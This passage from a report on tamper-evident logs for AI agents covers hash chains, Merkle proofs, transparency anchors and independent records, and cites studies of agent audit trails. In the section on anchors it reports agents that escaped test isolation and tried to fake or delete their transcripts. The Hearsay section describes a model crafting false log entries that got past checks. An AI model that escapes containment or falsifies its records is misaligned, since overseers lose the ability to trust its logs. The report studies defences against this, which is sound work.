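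*Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) assumes that nobody trusts the party that keeps the log and that auditors repeatedly ask it for proofs. With a hash chain, an auditor who holds only the latest hash has to work through every record between the event being checked and that hash. Crosby and Wallach estimated that proving one event was in a log of 80 million might take 800 megabytes of data this way, while their prototype, which used a tree, did it in 3 kilobytes.

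### Proving that one record of eight is in the log

A Merkle tree combines hashes in pairs until only one is left. For example, a tree might cover the eight entries from 48209 to 48216, the fifth of which is the camera's. Software hashes each entry to get *h*₁ to *h*₈. It then hashes *h*₁ and *h*₂ together to get *h*₁₂, and does the same for the other three pairs. It hashes the four results in pairs to get *h*₁₂₃₄ and *h*₅₆₇₈, then hashes those two together to get the root.

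Suppose the seller has a copy of entry 48213 and a trustworthy copy of the root. To prove that the entry is in the log, the marketplace sends an inclusion proof, the other hashes the seller needs to compute the root from the entry.

| Step | The marketplace supplies | The seller computes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | *h*₅, the hash of the entry |
| 2 | *h*₆ | *h*₅₆ = *H*(*h*₅, *h*₆) |
| 3 | *h*₇₈ | *h*₅₆₇₈ = *H*(*h*₅₆, *h*₇₈) |
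| 4 | *h*₁₂₃₄ | root = *H*(*h*₁₂₃₄, *h*₅₆₇₈) |

If the result equals the root the seller already holds, the entry is in the log exactly as the seller has it. With the employee's edit, step 1 would give a different *h*₅, and every later step would also give a different hash. To fake a proof, the marketplace would have to find two different inputs with the same hash. The seller sees only three hashes computed from the other seven entries, and these hashes reveal little if each entry has its own secret salt.

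Three hashes of 32 bytes make a proof of 96 bytes. Doubling the number of records adds one level to the tree and so only one hash to the proof. A billion records need 30 levels (2³⁰ is about 1.07 billion), so the proof takes 30 hashes, or 960 bytes. The prototype in *Right to History* fits this arithmetic, with proofs of 448 bytes, or 14 hashes, in a log of 10,000 agent actions.

The hash *h*₅₆ is computed from 64 bytes, *h*₅ followed by *h*₆. A dishonest operator could present those 64 bytes as a record, and the proof would work. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, prevents this by putting a 0 byte in front of each record and a 1 byte in front of each pair before hashing, so that no pair can pass for a record.

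### Proving that the log has only grown

An inclusion proof shows that one root covers a record, but the root changes whenever the log grows. An auditor who holds last week's root also needs to know that this week's root covers the same old records in the same order. A consistency proof shows this, and the auditor doesn't need the records themselves to check it.

Suppose the auditor kept the root, *h*₁₂₃₄, from when the log had four entries. The log now has eight entries, and the marketplace sends *h*₅₆₇₈. The auditor hashes *h*₁₂₃₄ and *h*₅₆₇₈ together and compares the result with the new root. If someone has since altered the third entry, the new tree contains a different value in place of *h*₁₂₃₄, and the marketplace can't supply a hash that makes the results match.

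If the old root covered six entries, the proof consists of *h*₁₂₃₄, *h*₅₆ and *h*₇₈. The auditor combines *h*₁₂₃₄ and *h*₅₆ to reproduce the old root, and uses all three to reproduce the new one. By the formula that Laurie and colleagues give, a consistency proof for a billion records needs at most 31 hashes.

The best-known use of these proofs is Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that browsers use to check a website's identity. A certificate authority, which issues these certificates, might give a criminal one for a bank's domain. The logs don't prevent that, but the bank can watch them for certificates it never requested. The IETF published the first version of the system as RFC 6962 in 2013 and the second, by Laurie and colleagues, as RFC 9162 in 2021. The designs are still changing, and the certificate authority Let's Encrypt reports in *Certificate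 Transparency (CT) Logs* that it has replaced its RFC 6962 logs with a newer type.

The operator of a Certificate Transparency log signs each root and returns a signed timestamp for each certificate it accepts, committing to add the certificate within a fixed time. If the operator misses that deadline or rewrites the log's history, the person who kept the signature can prove it. The marketplace could do the same for its decisions by attaching a signed receipt to the seller's notice. If it later couldn't produce an inclusion proof for the entry, the seller could take the receipt to a regulator.

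SCITT, the IETF architecture that Emirdag's format for agent records builds on, extends this idea from certificates to signed statements about any product. The IETF published it as a proposed standard, *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, in June 2026. A company signs a statement and sends it to a transparency service, which adds it to a log and returns a receipt containing an inclusion proof. The companion standard by Steele, Birkholz and colleagues, *CBOR Object Signing and Encryption (COSE) Receipts*, gives these receipts a common format, so one program can check receipts from different services. According to the IETF document, registration proves only that the company made the statement, which may still be false.

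### Two histories for two audiences

A dishonest marketplace could keep two logs and show one to the seller and the other to the regulator. The human approval field of entry 48213 might contain "None" in the seller's log and the colleague's name in the regulator's. Each log has its own tree and its own series of signed roots, and both pass every inclusion and consistency check. Researchers call this equivocation, a fork or a split view. Neither the seller nor the regulator can detect it alone, because each sees only one log.

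Certificate Transparency has the same weakness. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that a log can show different views to different clients, and conclude that users have to treat each log as a trusted third party. They mention gossip, in which clients compare the roots they have received, as a remedy, but do not define how it would work.

Crosby and Wallach build this comparison into their design. Clients must send auditors each signed root immediately, or the log's owner must publish its roots where all auditors will see the same ones. They also assume at least one auditor is honest. A log that nobody audits isn't tamper-evident in their sense, even if its tree is correctly built, because an owner who knows nobody will check a record can change it without being caught.

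The marketplace could print its latest root in every notice it sends. Two sellers could then compare notices and ask for a consistency proof between the two roots. The marketplace couldn't produce one if the roots came from different histories of the log. Few sellers would bother to check, so this would work mainly as a deterrent.

#### Witnesses

In newer systems, roots are compared by independent servers called witnesses, which store the last root they received from each log. When a log has a new root, a witness requests a consistency proof and adds its own signature only if the proof is valid. Transparency.dev, an open-source project for building such logs, recommends that users require signatures from a minimum number of witnesses out of a fixed group.

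Suppose the group has ten witnesses and users accept a root only if at least seven have signed it. To get two conflicting roots accepted, the marketplace would need seven signatures on each, so at least four witnesses (7 + 7 − 10) would have to sign both. An honest witness wouldn't do that, so the marketplace would need at least four dishonest ones.

Witnesses sign a root without reading the records it covers, so somebody else has to check whether the entries are true. Users' software also has to verify the log. According to Valsorda, a cryptography engineer, programs that use the newer logs check the inclusion proof, whereas those that use Certificate Transparency rely on the log's signed timestamp. Transparency.dev's *Transparency Logs* warns that developers often do only some of the necessary checks and believe they have verified the log.

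Witness infrastructure is still at an early stage. Transparency.dev lists staging witnesses run by a Google team and says a production version is in preparation. IPng's *Certificate Transparency* also describes testing and staging witnesses in operation and a production one under construction. A platform that wanted to rely on witnesses today would probably have to recruit some itself.

#### Keeping the anchor away from the AI system

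An anchor, a copy of the root held by a party that the log's owner doesn't control, also matters when the AI system itself might interfere with the records. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) cites an incident in which OpenAI models escaped their isolation during internal cybersecurity tests and gained access to outside systems, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. Investigators from METR and Redwood Research found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. They also documented attempts to fake, edit or delete transcripts of the agents' actions. Anchors would have made it harder to rewrite any transcript that was already anchored, though they wouldn't have stopped the agents from communicating.

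### The Agent Flight Recorder

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, September 2026) combines these techniques in a log for AI agents and measures what each one contributes. The prototype, about 1,500 lines of Python, writes a record with eight fields for each step an agent takes. For an agent that buys the €150 camera, the fields might look like this.

| Field | What it holds | The camera purchase |
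|---|---|---|
| Intent | The action the model proposed | Buy the listing for €150 |
| Policy evaluation | The rules that software checked, and the verdict | Below the user's €200 limit, so allow |
| Human approval | Who approved, when, and what they saw | The user, at 09:15, on a payment screen |
| Execution | The command that actually ran | A payment request for €150 |
| Effects | What changed | Payment accepted, order created |
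| Context provenance | The sources the agent used, and whether the setting was a test or live | A hash of the listing page; live |
| Code provenance | Hashes of the agent's software and tools | The shopping tool's hash |
| Delegation provenance | Which other agent asked for the action, and with what authority | None |

Separate fields for intent and execution let an investigator see whether the software ran something other than what the model proposed. The recorder leaves out the model's reasoning, partly for privacy and partly because some model providers forbid logging it. Bindschaedler and colleagues recommend that in real use the approval field include the approver's cryptographic signature. Without one, the marketplace employee could enter a colleague's name before the log was sealed, and the hashes would not reveal the false entry.

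Two programs can write the same data differently, for instance with the fields in another order, and would then get different hashes. The recorder avoids this with a binary format that allows only one way to write each record. It links the records in a hash chain, and after every batch, usually of 100 events, it builds a Merkle tree. The paper calls a batch an epoch. If *Mₜ* is the root of batch *t*'s tree, the recorder computes

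*Rₜ* = *H*(*Mₜ* ‖ *Rₜ₋₁*)

where ‖ means that one value follows the other. Each *Rₜ* therefore depends on all the batches before it, and removing a whole batch leaves a visible gap. The recorder sends *Rₜ* to a public blockchain, along with a link to the previous value. The contents of the records stay off the chain.

#### What each layer detected

The researchers tested five configurations, each adding one layer to the last. They edited, deleted or reordered records at ten positions in a log of 10,000 events, eight spread through the log and the final two. For the fourth attack, a fork, they recorded a second history that branched from the original.

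| Configuration | Median time per event | Bytes per event | Edits and deletions found | Reorderings found | Forks found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline: plain text log | 20.3 µs | 272 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Schema: adds the eight fields and binary format | 6.0 µs | 476 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Chain: adds the hash chain | 48.2 µs | 477 | 90% | 100% | 0% |
| Merkle: adds a tree for each batch | 48.8 µs | 512 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
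| Full: adds the blockchain anchor | 47.6 µs | 512 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

None of the configurations raised a false alarm. The hash chain scored 90% because it missed one attack in ten, the one on the last record. If the researchers had tried all 10,000 positions, the same weakness would have produced a score of 99.99%. More importantly, the attacks it caught must have left the later records unchanged, because an attacker who rebuilt the rest of the chain would pass its check every time.

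The Merkle tree fixed the problem with the last record because the recorder had stored that record's hash when it closed the batch. This works as long as nobody also alters the stored hashes. *Right to History* concedes that someone with full control of the computer could change its storage and rebuild the whole tree, so the 100% in the Merkle row doesn't apply to a dishonest owner. Detecting that kind of tampering requires a copy outside the owner's control.

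The fork test compared the second history's roots with those anchored for the original. All ten forks gave different roots. A matching root would have meant a software fault or a broken hash function, so the 100% detection rate confirms that the code works but doesn't estimate how often real forks would be detected. In practice, someone has to fetch the anchored root and compare it with the root of the history they were given.

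#### What it cost

The full system took about 48 microseconds per event, about 27 more than the plain log, which took 20. The paper's abstract presents the full 48 as added time. Both figures are tiny compared with the time an agent spends waiting for a website. About one event in a hundred took around 30 milliseconds, because it closed a batch and the software had to sign a transaction for the blockchain. According to the paper, a production system would submit the transaction in the background.

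To estimate the cost of anchoring, they made 100 transactions on a test network and measured the computation the blockchain charged for. They then applied assumed fees for Ethereum, a large public blockchain, and for a layer-2 chain. A layer-2 chain is a cheaper network that processes transactions in batches and settles them on a main chain such as Ethereum. The results for 100,000 events, at one event a second, were as follows.

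| Events per anchor | Longest time without an anchor | Cost on a layer-2 chain | Cost on Ethereum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 seconds | $22.95 | $68,850 |
| 100 | 100 seconds | $2.30 | $6,885 |
| 1,000 | About 17 minutes | $0.23 | $689 |

The cost depends on the number of anchors and hardly at all on the number of records. With only 1,000 removals a day, the marketplace would take almost two and a half hours to fill a batch of 100, so it would do better to anchor at fixed intervals. Anchoring once a minute, or 1,440 times a day, would cost about $3.30 a day on the layer-2 chain and $9,900 on Ethereum at the paper's assumed prices.

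#### Searching the records

The researchers also planted failures in invented incidents and tried to find them in the logs. In one incident, a malicious instruction in a document misled an agent, and the researchers looked for the safety rule that had evaluated the harmful action. A text search of the plain log returned 79 matches, one of them correct (a precision of 0.013). A search for the delegation behind the action returned 13 matches, also with one correct (0.077). Searches on the labelled fields returned only correct results (1.0).

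This improvement comes from the labels, not the cryptography. A company could get it by storing the same eight fields in an ordinary database. The comparison also favours the new system, because few companies with a mature audit system would investigate an incident by searching raw text. Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge that their baseline was plain logging, and that they wrote the questions themselves instead of giving real incidents to independent investigators.

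Most of the evidence comes from synthetic workloads, which are streams of events that a program generated from assumed frequencies. The researchers repeated the timing tests 30 times with different streams, but ran the detection and search tests only once. They also replayed five real traces from a coding agent, totaling 38 events, with no approvals or delegations. The full system again took longer than plain logging, by about 14 microseconds. The detection results should carry over to real logs, because they follow from how hashes work. The search results might not, and the timings will vary with the size of the records. The paper also reports that, of the versions tested, only the blockchain one let a neutral outsider verify the log, but the researchers didn't test any other kind of anchor.

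### Whom each anchor requires people to trust

The marketplace could anchor its roots in at least four ways. The simplest is to sign each root, also called a digest, and hand out copies. It could instead register its roots with a transparency log that another organisation runs. A timestamping authority offers a narrower service. It receives a hash, adds the time and signs both. The marketplace could also write its roots to a public blockchain.

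| Anchor | Whom or what a checker has to trust | Could the marketplace keep two histories? |
|---|---|---|
| Signed digest | The holder of the signing key | Yes, by signing both |
| Transparency log | The log's operator, or enough of its witnesses | Not secretly, since both roots would be in the log |
| Timestamping authority | The authority's clock and signing key | Yes, by getting a timestamp for each |
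| Public blockchain | The network, which must keep running and not reverse old transactions | Not from a single account that everyone knows in advance |

A signed digest takes little computation to produce and works well if the signer has no stake in the dispute. Amazon's CloudTrail, for example, issues digests for its cloud customers' logs. Two customers in a dispute with each other can rely on these digests, but Bindschaedler and colleagues note that a customer in a dispute with Amazon would have to trust Amazon.

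A timestamp prevents backdating. If the authority stamped a root at 10:45 on 14 May, the entries under that root existed by then. Brömme stresses that an entry could be much older than its anchor, and that the order of anchors on a blockchain may differ from the order of events. The authority doesn't check whether it has already stamped a conflicting root for the same log, so the marketplace could get timestamps for both of its histories in the same minute and decide later which one to show.

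Delay weakens every kind of anchor, because the marketplace can rewrite a batch as often as it likes until it sends the root outside the company. If it normally anchors every minute and one day waits six hours, it has had six hours to edit. Someone has to watch for such gaps and ask about them.

### For and against blockchains

The best argument for a public blockchain is that companies can use it without first agreeing on a log or an authority they both trust. They may have no such agreement when one company's agent hires another's and the job goes wrong. Bindschaedler and colleagues argue that a public blockchain is the only one of these anchors with this advantage. Anyone can read it, and a root recorded on it remains available if the company that wrote it goes bankrupt.

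The parties still have to agree on which blockchain account belongs to the marketplace. The paper suggests that the operator publish this separately, for example in a signed document. Other people must have the document before a dispute begins, because otherwise the marketplace could anchor a different history from each of two accounts and later point to the more convenient one.

Many layer-2 blockchains rely on a single server to order transactions. If it fails or rejects a transaction, new roots may go unanchored for a while. Users can usually bypass the server by submitting transactions directly to the main chain, for a higher fee. Fees and exchange rates fluctuate, and the most recent transactions on a chain can occasionally be undone.

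A blockchain seems to add little for a platform's decisions about its users, because disputes over them take place under a legal system that already has regulators, courts and dispute bodies. The marketplace could send its root to two of these bodies every minute, using 32 bytes each time and paying no fees. Bindschaedler and colleagues themselves write that a hash chain with write-once storage is enough for internal audits, and that a transparency log or timestamping authority may be the better choice for parties who have already agreed on an auditor. The case for a blockchain is stronger in disputes between agents of unrelated companies in different countries.

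None of these methods makes a log immutable, though companies often sell the logs that way. An owner can rebuild a hash chain on its own disk. Crosby and Wallach call it impractical to prevent a dishonest log owner from destroying or altering records, and aim only to detect it. The SCITT standard lets a transparency service roll its log back to an earlier point after someone steals its signing keys. Even on a blockchain, only a 32-byte root is hard to change, and the marketplace can still delete the records it was computed from.

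## Why an unaltered log can still be incomplete or false

Suppose the marketplace's software removes a listing and crashes before writing the log entry. The hash chain and the anchored root still pass every check, because an entry that was never written doesn't break any link in the chain. An entry that was false when written also passes these checks.

### How honest software loses records

*No Decision Without a Record* (Shaw, 2026) gives the example of an agent that asks for permission to refund $450, receives it, and issues the refund. A moment later the database crashes and loses its last few seconds of writes. After the restart, the log's chain is shorter but still verifies.

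Shaw's remedy is for the service that approves or refuses an agent's actions to save each decision to disk before it answers, and to return an error if it can't. Shaw tested this in 70 runs, nearly all with a deliberate fault such as a crash, a full disk or a cut connection, and compared 155,946 requests with the log. Every decision that a client received had a record. Shaw then changed a database setting so that the database confirmed each write before the data reached the disk. Across five runs with a crash, the log lost seven decisions that clients had already received, but every chain still passed verification.

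Writing the log record first slows the system. On Shaw's laptop, one customer's chain handled a median of 58.5 decisions a second. That is more than enough for 1,000 removals a day, but 100 million feed refreshes a day come to about 1,157 a second, which would take at least 20 such chains. The log also contained decisions that may never have led to an action. In the fault tests, it recorded 4,548 decisions that reached the client after its two-second deadline and 287 for requests that got no answer.

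This test could compare requests with records only because every request went through the service. No check of records can establish whether every relevant action was recorded, according to an IETF draft that Shaw quotes. The Agent Flight Recorder has the same limit, since Bindschaedler and colleagues guarantee the integrity of the events it records but not that every event reaches it.

An entry may also contain too little to be useful. *Auditable Agents* (2026) distinguishes actions that a log covers from actions that someone can reconstruct from it. A log might show that an agent queried a database but leave out the query and the data that came back. An agent's closing report leaves out far more. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) found that, in 5,115 sessions with coding agents, the average report omitted 91% of the agent's actions. Much of this is ordinary summarising, because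 the median session had 59 actions and the median report made four claims.

### The Hearsay study

*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether someone who wasn't present during an agent's run can check the record of it. The program that runs the agent usually also writes this record. This program, called a harness, passes messages between the language model and its tools.

The researchers first examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting the software that wrote it. Thirteen have no such record at all, and the other three keep a log that only the framework writes, in one case with a checksum. The researchers used a language model to classify the frameworks from their source code, and a second company's model also identified none that qualified. People rechecked some of the study's other findings about the frameworks,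 but not this one.

Next, the researchers added a hash chain to the records kept by a coding tool called aider and made the tool write false records. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. All 28 records passed the hash check because aider had computed the hashes from the false versions.

Some records had gaps that nobody had deliberately introduced. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, accepts one tool call per reply. If the model sends several at once, or adds an argument that SWE-agent doesn't accept, the harness rejects the reply and requests another, but saves neither the reply nor the rejection. With OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as the model, 19 of 28 records had missing tool calls, and 37 of the 412 calls the model made (9%) were missing. SWE-agent had rejected nearly all of these, so the records mostly omit attempts rather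 than completed actions. Those attempts still matter to an investigator who wants to know what an agent tried before it did something permitted. Across 365 unaltered records from five harnesses, Dai and colleagues found 33 that would mislead a reader, nearly all of them from SWE-agent.

#### What careful readers missed

In the main experiment, five harnesses each ran 14 programming tasks twice, producing 140 records. Three language models had to identify from each record what the agent had done, what fault it was working on, and whether anyone had altered the record. They identified the fault in 91%, 81% and 74% of runs, but none did so in more than 17% when given only the finished code.

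They did much worse at noticing false records. The researchers altered one item in each of 115 records and showed each altered copy and its original in separate sessions. Three people from a panel of 20 also judged each copy.

| Reader | Altered copies it called altered | Originals it called altered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
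| Human panel, by majority | 37% | 10% |

Claude Sonnet 5 was the best at telling altered records from genuine ones, but it still missed half of the alterations. It was also the model behind the agents in these runs, which may have helped it. Gemini caught more alterations, but only by also flagging two in five genuine records as altered.

The models also overrated their evidence. They had to quote the passages behind each answer and say which passages rested on more than the agent's own words. The share of passages they put in this group was 18 to 55 percentage points higher than the share under the researchers' labelling rule.

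#### What a second record revealed

A second writer is an independent party that keeps its own record of the same events. In the study, a process outside the harness kept a ledger of every message between the harness and the model, every program started and every file changed. Software then compared the ledger with the harness's record to find events the harness had omitted and entries it had invented or changed.

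In the fairest test, in November 2026, the researchers fixed the comparison rules before running three harnesses 84 times with GPT-5.5. The checks caught 64 of 66 alterations: 29 of 30 omissions, 19 of 19 additions and 16 of 17 changes. The check for additions and changes flagged none of the 84 unaltered records. The check for omissions flagged 15 of them, all from SWE-agent, and all 15 were missing tool calls.

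To check that the rules didn't avoid false alarms simply by never flagging anything, Dai and colleagues compared 199 unaltered records with ledgers from different runs, and the rules flagged all 199. In an earlier test, the checks caught 109 of 115 alterations, but with only the exceptions named in advance, they also flagged 37 of the 115 originals. After seeing those records, the researchers added exceptions that reduced the 37 to one.

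A language model also studied the rules and tried to add false entries that would pass. It found one gap, and 35 of its 100 attempts got past the original check. A one-line fix, made after the first 50 attempts, stopped all of the second 50.

Two records can agree and both be wrong if they draw on the same source. In another test, the harness gave the model a false test result and wrote the same result in its record. The message log matched that record, but in all 11 runs where this happened, the operating system's report of whether the test program had succeeded showed that the result was false. Similarly, if a marketplace's decision log and an auditor's copy both take the €600 market price from one faulty database, comparing them won't reveal the error.

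Whoever runs the second writer could also rewrite the ledger. Here the model's provider had stored its own copies of all 708 model calls, which allowed a further check, and every copy matched the ledger exactly. In runs of two other harnesses, the provider returned copies of only 426 of 584 calls.

All this evidence comes from coding agents on tasks of at most seven minutes, with one operator. The study did not test the method on moderation or ranking.

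### What a claim must name before anyone can check it

A company that keeps two records still has to say what they are meant to prove. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) uses the example of an invented firm whose AI agent emails documents. The firm claims that "a person approves every external email". Nobody can check this claim, because the firm doesn't say what counts as approval, which emails are covered or where the evidence is. Zhao requires a claim to name four things.

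| What the claim must name | In the firm's case |
|---|---|
| The policy and its version | P-7, version 3: before sending, a signed-in person must approve a grant (a recorded permission) that covers the recipient and the attachment |
| The actions and period | Emails with attachments that the agent sent outside the firm in March 2026 |
| The records, and who writes them | The agent's log, the authorization server's log of grants, and the mail gateway's log of deliveries |
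| The decision rule | How the records lead to a verdict |

An auditor must also be able to obtain the records. The verdict is SUPPORTED if the evidence shows that the records captured every email in scope and that each one complied. It is CONTRADICTED if the records establish even one violation. Otherwise it is UNDECIDABLE, and the auditor names the missing record. Zhao then evaluates the claim under five states of the evidence.

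| State | What the auditor has | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| A | The agent's settings, which include an approval step | UNDECIDABLE, because settings don't show what the agent sent |
| B | Three logs that agree on one email and show prior approval | This email complied, but the others need checking |
| C | A delivered email, a confirmation in the agent's chat window, and a complete grant log with no matching grant | The claim is CONTRADICTED |
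| D | An email with no grant named in the agent's log, and a grant log that lost the hour in question | UNDECIDABLE for this email |
| E | A signed agent log that verifies and lists three emails, and a gateway log that lists four | UNDECIDABLE for the fourth email |

P-7 requires a grant from the server, but in state C the agent's own interface recorded the confirmation. The finding is only that the policy was not met, and the user may well have meant to send the email.

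State D, like state C, has no grant on file. The grant log in state C was complete, so a missing grant means nobody gave one, but in state D the server may have recorded a grant and then lost it.

In State E, the agent's log is intact but does not match an independent log. The agent may have sent the fourth email by another route, its log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the same account. Determining which happened would require the gateway to record which program sent each email.

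### Why a company's own records cannot show that every action complied

Zhao proves this with two possible worlds. The proof assumes that the audited company can leave actions out of its log but never invents any. It also assumes that independent parties accurately record what passes through them, and that the company can't alter their records. A decision rule is sound if it never returns a false SUPPORTED or a false CONTRADICTED.

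| | World 1 | World 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Emails the agent sent | *a* and *b*, both approved | *a* and *b*, both approved, and *c*, not approved |
| The company's log | *a*, *b* | *a*, *b* |
| The gateway's log | *a*, *b* | *a*, *b*, *c* |
| Did every email comply? | Yes | No |

An auditor who reads only the company's log sees the same evidence in both worlds, so the rule must return the same verdict in both. That verdict must be UNDECIDABLE, because SUPPORTED would be wrong in World 2 and CONTRADICTED would be wrong in World 1.

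If every action a company took complied, its log is identical to the one it would have if it had also taken one forbidden action and left it out. This is true for a log of any length, so a sound rule can never return SUPPORTED from the company's own records. Signatures, hash chains and anchors don't help, because the omitted action changes neither the entries nor the root.

If a marketplace claims that a member of staff reviews every removal, log entries that name a reviewer can't prove the claim, however many there are. But one removal missing from a complete, independent record of reviews is enough to disprove it.

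The assumption that the company never invents an action is generous, as the false records in the Hearsay study show. The main result still holds without this assumption, because dropping it only adds more possible histories that are consistent with the same log. However, dropping it weakens contradictions that rely on the company's own entries.

One objection to the proof is that it requires certainty, while financial auditors work with samples and tolerate small errors. Zhao doesn't consider sampling or the size of errors, and hasn't tested the method in a real audit. The gateway's log supports the claim only if no email can leave by another route.

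### Estimating what every log missed

When several incomplete records exist, statistics can sometimes estimate how many actions are missing from all of them. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) adapts a method that biologists use to count wild animals. Its two sources are the agent's logs and the changes still visible in files, accounts and sent mail when the agent has finished.

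Suppose 100 actions appear in both sources, 150 only in the logs and 40 only in the end state. The end state therefore shows 100 of the 250 logged actions, or 40%. If it shows the same share of the unlogged actions, the 40 it reveals imply 100 unlogged actions, of which 60 appear nowhere. As a formula,

missing from both = (only in the logs × only in the end state) ÷ in both = 150 × 40 ÷ 100 = 60

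and the agent took 350 actions in total.

Theodoro tested this on a system while repeatedly shutting down its logging components. In 269 of 277 runs, the 95% interval around the estimate contained the true number. Another 23 runs had technical problems, mostly because of the laptop that ran them. If those count as failures, the result no longer clearly meets the 90% standard Theodoro had set in advance. When the estimate used two logs that failed at the same time and no end state, the interval contained the true number in only 10 of the 277 runs.

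The method gives no warning when it fails. In a simulation where the agent ran many actions through a batch tool and no log listed them individually, the interval contained the true value 76% of the time. When the logs were a fifth more likely to lose the kinds of action that the end state doesn't show, it contained the true value 19% of the time. Theodoro therefore lists six conditions that someone must check in the system's design. These include that investigators can match records of the same action exactly, and that at least two logs itemise every route an action can take.

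The method suits accidental losses rather than deliberate omissions. A company that hides actions on purpose would choose which ones to hide, which would break the assumption behind the estimate.

### Who could be the second writer for a platform

For most platform decisions, someone outside the company sees the result, and almost nobody sees how the system reached it.

| Decision | Possible second writer | What its record could show | What it would miss |
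|---|---|---|---|
| A removed post or listing | The user, or a web archive | That the item was online and then disappeared | The score, the threshold and the model version |
| A ranked feed | Software on the user's device | Which items appeared, and in what order | The other candidates and their scores |
| A purchase by an agent | The shop, the payment processor or the user's bank | The item or amount, and the time | The user's instruction and the options the agent rejected |
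| An email from an agent | The recipient, or the mail provider | The text and the time it arrived | Drafts and failed attempts |
| A language model's reply | The model's provider, if it is a different company | The prompt and the reply | What the software did with the reply |

#### Removed posts and ranked feeds

Users could jointly check a removal log. If 100 of the affected sellers, chosen at random, each asked for an inclusion proof from the log that holds 990 of the day's 1,000 removals, there would be about a 65% chance that at least one of them would find an entry missing. With 300 sellers, the chance would be about 97%. Sellers can ask for a proof only if they notice the decision, so this wouldn't work for a listing that the marketplace had moved to the fortieth page of results without telling the seller.

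A regulator's copy of a record is less independent if the platform writes it. Large platforms in the EU send reasons for their moderation decisions to the user and to a public database, but they write both versions. The database copy can expose a later change to the platform's own record, but it can't reveal a content removal that the platform never reported.

A program on the user's device can record the feed as it appeared, but not the other candidates that the platform considered, so it can't check a claim such as "we never rank posts by political opinion". It also can't record the classifiers' scores, which only the platform can access. The platform could let an auditor run a ledger inside its systems, at the point where the ranking or fraud model passes its result to the next program. Without such a ledger, the verdict on "we apply the same threshold to every seller" has to be UNDECIDABLE.

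#### An agent's purchase

Purchases are easier to check because other companies already keep records of them. If the agent's log shows one payment of €150 for the camera and the bank's record also shows one of €80 to the same shop, the user knows that something is missing. As with the fourth email, this doesn't prove that the agent made the second payment, since someone else may have used the card.

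When a small company rents a model, the model's provider can keep a useful second log. This doesn't help with OpenAI's Dots, because OpenAI both supplies the model and runs the agent. A user in a dispute with OpenAI would need records from the shop, the bank or the mail provider.

These records are in different formats, and users can't easily collect them. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes a common system called Sello. When an agent calls a service, it presents a token that names the user's public encryption key. The service carries out the request and writes a receipt with the time, the type of action, the result and hashes of the input and output. It encrypts the receipt so that only the user can read it, signs it and publishes it in a transparency log. The user can then find every receipt for that token without asking the agent or its operator.

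A receipt takes up 467 bytes. On a laptop, a service took about 0.45 milliseconds to create one and the user took about 0.28 milliseconds to check it, excluding network time. The main obstacle is that shops and other services have little reason to issue receipts. Figuera puts adoption in 2026 at zero.

*Agent Authenticator* (2026) describes a design that requires less of each service. A separate program signs every request an agent makes with the user's credentials and keeps a hash-chained log of those requests. Each request carries the latest hash, so every shop or bank the agent deals with receives an anchor for the log. The program also sends a regular signed signal, and a break in the signal shows that someone stopped the program. Actions that need no credentials, such as editing a file on the user's computer, don't pass through the program, so its log relies on the agent's software to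 report them.

### Costs, and ways around a second writer

The most serious drawback is the loss of privacy. A second writer for a personal agent learns what the user buys, whom they write to and when. Encryption only partly prevents this. Sello encrypts the contents of a receipt, but the receipt's unencrypted header shows which service signed it and which token the agent used, so an observer could count a user's dealings with a pharmacy. An erasure request also has to reach two organisations instead of one.

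*When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends fitting the evidence to each reader's role. An auditor might see the policy and model versions, while a person affected by an action would see only that action, the stated reason, the company responsible and how to contest it. Zhao would limit the second record to the fields that the decision rule needs. To check that every removal is in the log, for example, a second writer needs the listing's number and the time but not the seller's name.

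Storage and delay are smaller problems for agents than for ranked feeds. In the Hearsay study, the ledger needed at least 1.08 times the space of the original record, and in practice took up 2.78 times as much because two harnesses rewrote their whole file at every step. Logging each model call took about a millisecond. For the ranked feed in the earlier example, a second full copy would add another 13.6 terabytes a day. A second writer could keep a random sample instead, but it would have to choose the sample itself, after the platform had made its decisions, because a platform that knew which refreshes were in the sample could take more care with those.

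Second writers can also collude with the company they are supposed to check. A shop that depends on an agent's operator for its customers might sign a false receipt. Figuera's only protection is to involve several independent services, so that a real purchase leaves receipts at the shop, the payment processor and the delivery company. Even when the receipts are honest, the user may not receive all of them. If a log holds twenty receipts and its operator returns ten, each of the ten passes every check. The user would have to download the whole log or query several logs to find the rest.

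An action that bypasses the second writer appears in neither record. Dai and colleagues prevented this by confining each of the 84 GPT-5.5 runs so that its only outside connection went through the logging program. On a platform, actions can take many more routes. If an employee can take down a listing directly in the database, neither the decision log nor an auditor's ledger at the fraud classifier will show the removal, and the seller may be the only person outside the company who knows.

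## Proving which model and code made a decision

The camera's log entry lists fraud classifier 7.3. Even if nobody has altered the entry, the version number is only the marketplace's claim. The marketplace might have left version 7.2 on some servers by mistake, or run a cheaper model on purpose, and its software would still have written "7.3". A second writer that receives only the score can't determine which version ran, since two versions can give the same score.

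The marketplace could support its claim by publishing the code, supplying a cryptographic proof, using hardware that reports what it runs, or letting an auditor rerun some decisions.

### Published code: X's releases

A model needs code, which sets out the calculations, and weights, which are the numbers it learned in training. X is the only major social network that has published parts of its recommendation system, according to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026).

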